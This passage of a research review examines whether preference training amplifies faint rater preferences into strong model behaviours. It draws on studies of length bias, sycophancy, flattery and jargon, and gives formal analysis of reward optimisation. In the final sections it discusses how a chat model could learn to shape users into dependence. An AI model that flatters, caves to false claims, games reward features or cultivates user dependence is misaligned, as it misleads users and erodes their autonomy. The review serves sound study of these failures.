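When Fein and colleagues had these reward models score 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10, ignoring sign. That is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023, but the comparison is rough because the prompts and answers were different. The researchers then found the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones, and deleted it. This reduced the average correlation to 0.04 and lowered accuracy on a general benchmark by less than a percentage point.

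Some reward models still prefer longer text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models on pairs of short scenarios from an ethics test, and all five favoured the longer one. Each extra token raised the odds of a higher score by about 7–15%. Correcting for length barely changed the models' accuracy because the paired scenarios were nearly the same length on average. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several surface biases, alongside the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

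Many chat models have now also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where an algorithm like GRPO can lengthen answers without any human preference for longer ones. Long answers from a chat model in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about raters than they were in 2023, when RLHF was the main suspected cause.

Penalizing length can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice results didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

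Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlations between features of an answer. If a reward model favours both length and confidence, correcting for one still lets a model score higher through the other. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. They prove that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show which has happened, because the new bias may appear only in the answers a model writes after training against that reward. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward first, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in the resulting answers.

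## Did a slight preference for agreement and praise produce sycophancy?

Sycophancy is harder to trace than length because a researcher has to know what the user believes, whether the belief is true, and what the model would have told someone else. The best-known evidence that human preferences cause sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 tested five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) for four forms of it.

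| Form | What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Said they liked or disliked a poem, an argument or a maths solution | Judged the same text more kindly when the user liked it |
| Challenge | Replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often gave way: Claude 1.3 admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, GPT-4 on 42% |
| Answer | Suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure | Lost accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
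| Mimicry | Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the wrong name, though they could identify the poet when asked |

All five assistants had gone through training on human feedback, so these tests alone can't show what caused the behaviour.

### What the raters preferred

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues went back to the raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier, and which agreed better with the user. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply the rater had picked:

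P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of that feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the difference in scores comes from 23 named features instead of a language model. On pairs held back from the fitting, the regression picked the preferred reply 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

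No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to about 56%. This is close to the WebGPT annotators' 55.7% preference for longer answers. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was the most predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a reply that endorsed a user's false belief was favored for agreeing but penalized for being untrue.

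The preference for sycophancy may have been even fainter than this. GPT-4 labeled which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and matching a preference is often simply helpful. If a user asks for a dinner without meat, suggesting a lentil curry matches their preferences better than suggesting a roast chicken. The regression puts that in the same category as agreeing with a user who thinks the moon landing was a hoax.

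In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the colour red makes bulls angry. For each one, a model wrote a correction that explained the mistake. It also wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception, and the researchers used a reward model to choose a convincing one. Five crowd workers then judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

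The workers had not stated the belief themselves and could not look anything up, so a wrong choice is better evidence that the answer fooled them than that it pleased them. Training on such choices could teach a model to agree with false beliefs even if raters had no preference for agreement.

The researchers ran similar comparisons on the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but a preference for fuller answers could account for much of that figure. The sycophantic answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, although it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

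### What happened under optimisation pressure

A reward model that sometimes scores sycophantic answers higher does not necessarily make a chat model more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude 1.3, trained only to be helpful, write up to 32 answers to each prompt, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as the number of answers grew.

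They then began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for the truth regardless of his own opinions and the assistant agrees to give it. With this addition, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about which answers were sycophantic, but gave this too little weight in ordinary conversations.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects too. Feedback sycophancy rose both during the training of Claude 2 and in a second run with an older assistant and a different reward model. Mimicry rose during Claude 2's training, although it fell under best-of-N selection with the same reward model, and it showed no clear trend in the second run. Answer sycophancy rose only in the second run.

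Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that earlier training stages contributed, but add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

The evidence that raters' preferences caused these increases is weaker than it was for length. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the comparisons, the answers on Stack got shorter. Sharma and colleagues ran no equivalent test, and Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational.

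### Is praise a form of agreement?

None of the 23 features covered praise. The closest were friendliness, politeness and empathy, so the 15,000 comparisons can't show whether raters liked flattery.

Inside models, praise and agreement look like separate behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple sums and facts that the user sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and added praise to some of the replies. A language model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this activity over replies with praise and subtracted the average over replies without it, which gave a direction that corresponds to praise. They used the same method to find directions for agreeing with a false claim and for agreeing with a true one.

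In the model Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Pushing the model's activity along one direction made the matching behaviour more common and barely changed the other two. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

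Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, similarly found that flattering to win approval was distinct inside a model from agreeing out of warmth or to avoid conflict. This is weaker support, because most of their evidence comes from instructing the model to play characters who behave in these ways.

One round of training could still strengthen both agreement and praise, even if the two behaviours work separately inside the model. But a preference for praise has to be measured on its own, because a preference for agreement is not evidence of it.

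The closest thing to one is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question to gush over the user, then rewrote the gushing version into a plain one. Because both versions had been rewritten, they differed mainly in the gushing. In the paper's example, the gushing answer tells the user that they are "absolutely right to ask about exercise" and calls the question insightful.

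Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the gushing answer about half the time. Four reward models scored it higher about as often as people preferred it, or somewhat less. Three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time.

On this evidence, raters had no clear preference for flattery, and the reward models did not add one. But with 100 majority votes, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the study could easily miss a preference as faint as 56%. The reward models' choices also differed from the human majority's on about 41% of pairs, even though the overall rates were similar.

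The rewritten answers mix praise with agreement, so it is hard to tell whether people were indifferent to praise, agreement or both. The raters were also judging answers to other people's questions. Users may enjoy praise for their own questions more than a stranger does, so training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could have a different effect.

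A chat model trained on the choices of the language-model judges could learn to flatter even if no person preferred flattery. That would be a poor example of training amplifying a faint preference, because a judge's preference is strong if it picks the flattering answer four times out of five.

### Was the sycophancy there before preference training?

The main rival explanation is that models become sycophantic before preference training. They might learn it from human writing during pretraining, or during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The usual source for the pretraining explanation is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022). According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), that study found that large pretrained models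 already agreed with opinions the user stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, the writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the study's tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues tried to settle the question using 13 checkpoints (saved versions) from five families of open models. Each family included a purely pretrained model, which they call a base model, and at least one version trained further. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every option, which shows both the model's answer and how strongly the model favored it.

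A user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the model by more than the original answer's lead over the suggested one. Suppose a pretrained model favours the right answer over B by 1 point (measured in log-odds), and its fully trained descendant favours it by 5. If "I think the answer is B" moves both models 2 points toward B, only the pretrained model switches. In the real models, later training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. Counting changed answers can therefore make a trained model look more resistant to the user than it is.

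With this correction, the researchers found two kinds of sycophancy. The first appeared when the user's claim came in the same message as the question. Every pretrained model moved toward such claims, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who usually gets these things wrong. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions across the model families and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the finished model ranked the pair in the same order as the pretrained model it was trained from.

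Later training often made these effects larger, but the pattern came from pretraining. Some of it had little to do with trusting a source, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options shifted the models' answers at least half as much as a professor's endorsement of B.

The second behaviour appeared when the user objected to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their answers. With one exception, they abandoned at most a fifth of their correct answers at every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest ones. The trained models abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained models they were built from. The final versions dropped over half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

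This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so the study suggests that it begins during fine-tuning. In the Tülu-3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way the most, and DPO then reduced the behaviour. In the OLMo-2 family, DPO and the final stage increased it.

This doesn't fully rule out the raters' preferences as a cause. Example answers can reflect human preferences if people selected them, or if a model that had already gone through preference training wrote them. Yao and colleagues say they can't tell which part of a training recipe is responsible. They also report conflicting results from other 2026 studies. One found that models' tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training, and another found that small pretrained models abandon about half their answers when challenged. The main experiments by Yao and colleagues used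 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions and conversations of only two turns.

Evidence from inside models supports treating the two behaviours separately. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. In three models of similar size, one set of heads carried the user's stated opinion, however the user phrased it. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and lowered accuracy only slightly. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

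### How much of it is reasonable updating?

A helpful model should change its answer when a user gives it relevant information. If a traveller says that her train now leaves from platform 4, the model should use that platform instead of the one in an old timetable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of this useful ability, in which the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

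The researchers tested four models in use in 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and the better the source's stated track record, the more often they followed it. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so they did defer somewhat more to the user.

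The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading, but it is weaker evidence about where the habit came from. Preference training could have rewarded agreement many times and left a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

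The updating view fits how models respond to claims inside a question better than it fits how they give way in conversation. A model that updates reasonably should give up firm answers less readily than shaky ones. But when the user in Yao and colleagues' second experiment replied "I think the answer is X", most of the trained models gave up their firm answers nearly as readily. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of training after the first. Qwen2.5 came closer to reasonable updating, giving up almost all of its shakiest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

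The 2026 models differ widely. In a further test, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Adopting it was not always an error, because on half the questions the model had first answered incorrectly and the user suggested the correct answer. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore resisted users partly because it resisted correction in general. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also tended to make models less likely to accept good information from other sources.

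The same trade-off appeared when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero in each of two smaller open models. This reduced factual sycophancy, as intended, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections. The change did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or excessive validation of the user's moral views. A model that resists false claims may therefore still flatter users, and the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 cover only factual agreement.

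### How well does "reliably amplified" fit?

The answer depends on the form of sycophancy.

| Form | Evidence of a preference among raters | What preference training or selection did |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a claim made with the question | Faint, and mixed with following the user's legitimate wishes | Fell under best-of-N; rose clearly in one of two reinforcement learning runs |
| Giving way to a challenge | No direct measurement | Fell in Tülu-3, rose in OLMo-2 |
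| Repeating a user's mistake | No separate measurement | Fell under best-of-N; rose in one reinforcement learning run, no clear trend in the other |
| Kinder feedback on work the user likes | No direct measurement | Rose in both reinforcement learning runs |
| Praise | About even, in a small test | No measurement before and after |

"Reliably amplified" best describes biased feedback, but the evidence comes from only two training runs, both of Anthropic models, and nobody in these studies measured how strongly raters preferred such feedback. The studies did measure a preference for factual agreement, but optimisation sometimes reduced that behaviour. Where models gave way when challenged, they already tended to do so before preference training.

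Sycophancy is therefore a less clear precedent than length. It shows that preference training can strengthen a tendency to please the user, and that it may fail to remove one that earlier training produced. That failure doesn't require the training to detect a faint preference, only that the raters' choices don't discourage the tendency strongly enough.

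## How can training turn a faint preference into a strong behaviour?

First, fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons cancels out the raters' random errors and leaves any tendency they share. Optimisation then moves the chat model toward responses that the reward model scores higher, which can make the tendency much stronger in the chat model than it was in the raters' choices.

### Pooling the comparisons

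One WebGPT annotator might pick the shorter answer because the longer one contains a mistake, and another might click the wrong button. Over many comparisons, these effects cancel out if they are independent of each other and of length, but a general preference for longer answers remains.

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of 19,600 comparisons. If length had made no difference, the share would typically have missed 50% by

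0.5 / √19,600 = 0.0036

or about 0.36 percentage points. The actual gap of 5.7 points is 16 times as large, so it lies 16 standard errors from chance. About 700 comparisons would have been enough to put the same preference three standard errors from chance.

Sixteen standard errors means that the preference is almost certainly real, but it is still only 55.7%. A reward model that fitted it perfectly would give the longer answer a lead of just 0.23 points. (The one that Singhal and colleagues trained relied on length more heavily than that, apparently because it had learned little else.)

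Pooling evidence across comparisons works well for length because nearly every pair of answers differs in length, so each pair adds a little evidence. It works only for features that the reward model can detect across very different answers.

The figure of 16 is correct only if the comparisons are independent, and raters who share an employer and instructions may well make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the problem with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of judgements by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group of similar raters and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 judgements provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Dividing WebGPT's number of comparisons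 by 20.9 would reduce its 16 standard errors to 3.5. That would still be fairly strong evidence of a preference, but the correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

Correlation makes a shared preference harder to estimate but no smaller. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and without conditions. Suppose a fifth of all judgements come from raters affected in this way, and that they are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer as a result. The overall preference then shifts by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

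The usual quality checks would probably miss a bias that raters share. Developers often look for raters who disagree with the others, but raters with the same bias agree. They also test the reward model on comparisons held back from training. If the same raters made those comparisons, a reward model that has learned their bias scores better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of distress as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. But their statistical argument doesn't depend on distress, and it applies equally to a shared liking for long answers or for agreement.

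### From a small reward gap to a large change

Suppose 56% of a canteen's customers prefer rice to potatoes, and the cook can make only one. If he wants to please as many people as possible, he makes rice every day. Training a chat model to maximise reward works in a similar way, except that the penalty for moving away from the base policy limits how far the model shifts.

Shapira and colleagues start from the standard result for how far the model should move. For the training aim described earlier, average reward minus the penalty, the best possible policy is

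new(y) = base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, r(y) is its score, β is the optimisation pressure, as before, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0 the probabilities don't change.

They then prove what happens to any particular behaviour. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the others. Then

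new rate − base rate = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The behaviour therefore grows exactly when the base policy's answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(β r) than those that don't. Under weak pressure, this comes down to the reward gap: if answers with the behaviour score higher on average, the behaviour grows.

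For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 56% of the time, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward gap is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.24β), which is the same as (0.56/0.44)^β. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the results are as follows:

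| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 35% |
| 10 | 11 | 83% |
| 25 | 415 | 99% |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by the raters' preference ratio once, so a base policy that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 56% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. At β = 10, the formula multiplies the odds by that ratio ten times, and the behaviour becomes much stronger than the preference behind it. Developers who use DPO often set the penalty weight to 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10 in this notation.

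Other influences on the reward need not weaken the effect. Suppose clear explanations also score higher, and agreeing and correcting answers are equally likely to be clear. The optimal policy then gives clearer answers, and agreement still rises from 30% to 83% at β = 10. Once a reward model has learned a faint preference, unrelated variation in ratings doesn't shrink its effect on the optimal policy, even though that variation made the preference hard to detect in the skeptic's argument.

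Real training stops short of this optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that finds the best possible policy. An actual training run has limited comparisons, a limited budget and a model that can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. The table therefore shows how much a faint preference could change a model's behaviour, and a real run with the same β might change it much less.

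Best-of-N selection needs no such idealisation, because it involves no training. In the agreement example, it returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which happens 76% of the time with four answers and 97% with ten. Because selection depends only on how the answers rank, these figures would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 50.1% of the time. With a realistic reward model, other features also affect the ranking, so a lead of 0.24 points often isn't enough to put an agreeing answer first.

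### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's, taken from the study by Sharma and colleagues. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

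The correction scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different model. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from other models, so the reward gap carried over to a model it wasn't measured on. A version of this model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall, but that comparison covers only one pair of models, and best-of-N remains the better test of the theory.

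The 30–40% figure is less secure. An instruction to support the user may also make the answers warmer or more confident, and the comparison didn't control for sentiment or length. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging answers would then appear to reward agreement. Some prompts also contain no real error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

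Because the reward gap drives the growth, removing the gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents agreement with false beliefs from rising above the base policy's level. The correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer. In the example above, that amount equals the gap, 0.24. They didn't train a model with this correction. It would require a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model under optimisation pressure might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

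Shapira and colleagues also suggest why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like an answer because it sounds supportive, or because the rater holds the same false belief as the user. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person holds the belief. They therefore conjecture, but do not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' ratings. If the conjecture is right, a thumbs up from an ordinary user is a riskier signal than a paid annotator's choice, because users almost always rate answers to their own prompts.

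### When does a faint preference fail to grow?

Training can't change a behaviour much unless the behaviour already varies. If the base policy agrees with a certain false belief once in a million answers, the same reward gap at β = 10 raises the rate to about 11 in a million. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user thinks. In theory a large enough β would overcome this, and at β = 57 the model would agree about half the time. But a real training run can't reward an answer that the model never writes. This obstacle is more serious for user-shaping than for long answers or agreement, which were both common before preference training.

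A rare but intense dislike can also outweigh many mild likes. Suppose a user believes that sweating cures a cold. Most answers that agree with him recommend a warm blanket, and raters prefer these to a correction 56% of the time. But one in twenty recommends several hours in a sauna, and raters reject those 99.9% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 53% of all comparisons with corrections, but their average score is 0.12 points lower, because such consistent rejection puts the sauna answers 6.9 points below a correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how often agreement wins, unless it wins every time.

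This protection is weaker than it looks. In the sauna example, agreement declines only while β is below about 0.12. Under more pressure, the optimal policy stops recommending the sauna but keeps recommending the blanket, and at β = 10 it agrees 82% of the time, almost as often as it would if nobody had mentioned a sauna. The dislike protects users for longer if the model can't separate the two kinds of agreement, because then it can avoid the answers people hate only by agreeing less.

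When a preference doesn't grow, the most common reason is probably that training rewards something incompatible with it more. When the user is wrong, an answer usually can't both agree and be accurate. If agreement adds 0.24 points to the score and accuracy adds 0.40, an agreeing answer scores 0.16 points lower than an accurate one. At β = 10, the share of agreeing answers then falls from 30% to 8%, even though the raters like agreement as much as before. This conflict may be why some forms of sycophancy fell under best-of-N selection in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

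Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are superb and score 5. Agreement scores higher on average, and at β = 0.5 its share of answers rises from 30% to 39%. But as β increases, the exponential weighting increasingly favours the best answers, so at β = 2 most answers are superb corrections and agreement drops to 1.4%. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that the average reward gap doesn't always predict the effect of strong optimisation. A short training run may therefore be a poor guide to the results of a longer one.

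### Do people only notice the preferences that grew?

Length bias and sycophancy are well known because users and researchers noticed them in finished models. Raters may have had dozens of other slight preferences, such as for a certain kind of opening sentence or for metric units, that training never amplified and nobody would cite as precedents. Two well-known cases therefore can't establish how often training amplifies faint preferences. It could also happen more often than the known cases suggest, since some preferences may have grown into habits that are hard to see, and nobody has counted those either.

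A better estimate would come from choosing many features in advance, measuring how much raters prefer each one, and then measuring how strongly each appears in the trained model. Sharma and colleagues measured rater preferences for 23 features but tested finished assistants only for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of answers: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, a preference about as faint as the one for length in WebGPT.

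The researchers gave every feature the test already described for gushing answers, comparing the reward models' choices with people's on rewritten pairs. The outcome varied by feature:

- The reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. They exaggerated the appeal of vague answers in much the same way.
- They strongly favoured structured answers, but so did the people who judged those pairs.
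- They did not exaggerate the appeal of gushing, sycophantic answers.

Jargon is the clearest new precedent, since reward models strongly preferred it after training on data with a 54.4% preference for it. The sycophancy result shows that a faint preference doesn't always become a strong one. However, the study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show whether chat models trained against these rewards would use more jargon. The selection problem also partly remains, because the researchers chose features that people had often observed in the output of language models.

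Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tracked a wider range of features from the training pairs to the trained model. Of the 32 features, 11 were qualities a model should learn, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 were incidental, such as sarcasm and writing style. They trained a Llama 2 chat model with DPO on pairs of its own answers. A language model then named the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected answers in 200 training pairs, and did the same for 200 pairs that each had one answer from before training and one from after.

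The two sets of differences had similar distributions. Features that often separated chosen answers from rejected ones also tended to change most noticeably in the trained model, whether they were useful or incidental. So the model learned more than one or two of the preferences in the data. This evidence makes length and sycophancy less likely to be exceptions, but it also suggests that a feature that rarely separates chosen from rejected answers is unlikely to dominate the result.

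The study counts how often each feature was among the three most prominent differences, not how much more the model displayed it, so it doesn't measure amplification directly. A faint preference might never rank among those three. The preferences came from a reward model instead of people, and each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers, which makes the differences larger than in typical human data.

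Another of Huang and Goyal's experiments suggests that consistency matters. They paired answers from two other models, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and labelled the same pairs in two ways. In the first set of labels, a reward model judged each pair and chose Gemma's answer about 70% of the time. In the second, Gemma's answer always won because Gemma was considered the stronger model. The share of noticeable changes that were real improvements fell from 29% with the first set to 19% with the second, and the model also picked up Gemma's style, including its emojis, though nobody had compared the answers and decided that emojis were better.

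## What does shaping a user require that pleasing a rater does not?

Suppose a man who has just opened a bakery tells a chat model that he turned down a large wedding order. The model can please him by calling the decision smart. It can also add, "Check with me before you answer the next one." Suppose he does, and the model repeats the suggestion every time. Three months later he won't take an order without asking the model first. He clicks thumbs up on almost everything because he feels he couldn't run the shop without its help.

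The praise is ordinary sycophancy, and the slow growth of dependence is user-shaping. They differ on six points:

| | Praising his decision | Making him depend on advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the payoff comes | In the rating of the same reply | Weeks later, in the ratings of other conversations |
| Whether the output can change the person who rates | It doesn't have to | It must, and the same person must rate again |
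| Whether it pays with most users | Plausibly, if most people mildly enjoy approval | Probably only with people inclined to lean on advice |
| How often the base policy tries it | Often | Single offers now and then, a steady pattern over months hardly ever |
| How large its effect on the rating is | Up to about six percentage points for agreement, in the 2023 data | Unknown, and probably tiny for a single offer |
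| Whether reward rises because the user changed | No | Yes |

The delay, the share of users, the frequency and the size of the effect all affect how many conversations training needs, and a developer could overcome any of them with enough data. The other two points are about causes. If nothing connects a change in the baker to the reward, more data won't help. People who see a difference in kind think ordinary preference training lacks this connection, while those who see a difference of degree think sycophancy already depends on a short version of it.

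### The case for a difference in kind

In standard RLHF, the chat model trains against a fixed reward model. The chat model could write "Check with me" a million times without any user reading the sentence or any annotator coming to depend on the model. The sentence earns reward only if the reward model gives high scores to text like it.

Live ratings restore the connection, since the baker reads the replies, changes, and rates again. But if training scores each reply only by its own rating, the reply gets no credit for raising the baker's ratings next month. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. The baker's dependence would raise later ratings, so there is an incentive to encourage it, but training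 on immediate ratings should keep that incentive hidden.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training does hide such incentives. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, much as an offer that mildly annoys the baker today might raise his ratings next month. An agent trained only on its current reward should learn to defect every time.

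Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm almost never cooperated. Many did after the researchers added population-based training, which runs several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to keep cooperating had higher rewards when compared, so the procedure copied them, even though each agent still learned only from immediate reward. Choosing between versions of a chat model by their thumbs-up ratings, as in the earlier example, could have a similar effect if the comparison ran for several months.

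An incentive can also become visible without such a comparison. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, and again counted only the current reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too. The reward for that earlier cooperation arrives now, and the algorithm credits it to the current action.

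The same error seems possible with the baker. If the model repeats its offer every month, he gives a high rating today because of the earlier offers, but the reply he rates contains a new one, so training reinforces the new offer. This is speculation, since the study used toy problems and no language models.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a type of article increased their interest in it. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. But among equally accurate systems, those trained this way changed users more than ordinarily trained ones only when accuracy was above 60%. A weak system may not find the incentive to change users even when training reveals it.

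The argument that shaping a user differs in kind from pleasing a rater is therefore stronger for a fixed reward model than for live ratings. A model can't change the annotator preferences that a fixed reward model was trained on. It could change the preferences of live raters, although training doesn't account for that effect. But when a fixed reward model scores whole conversations, a model could still be rewarded for influencing the user, because the transcript includes the user's messages. If annotators gave high marks to conversations that end with a grateful user, a model could earn reward by making the user grateful.

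*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains why a system can still have reason to change people even if it judges everything by the preferences they had at the start. The paper places work by Everitt and colleagues close to this approach. In one example, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. Becoming one is the best outcome by his initial preferences, so the system encourages him, even though he would dislike the life and become averse to poetry. Derek's case is also a counterexample to an alternative that the paper associates with Farquhar and colleagues, which judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the system.

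The paper also proves a condition under which ratings given along the way will favour influence. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, the system can permanently switch them from one to the other, and the switched person would give a higher average reward than the system could earn otherwise. Then, if training counts rewards over a long enough period, every optimal strategy switches the person. For example, suppose the baker gives a thumbs up 60% of the time now and would do so 70% of the time once dependent, and the system loses two thumbs up while making him dependent. It makes up that loss after 20 further conversations, so training that counts fewer than 20 does not favour the change.

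### The case for a difference of degree

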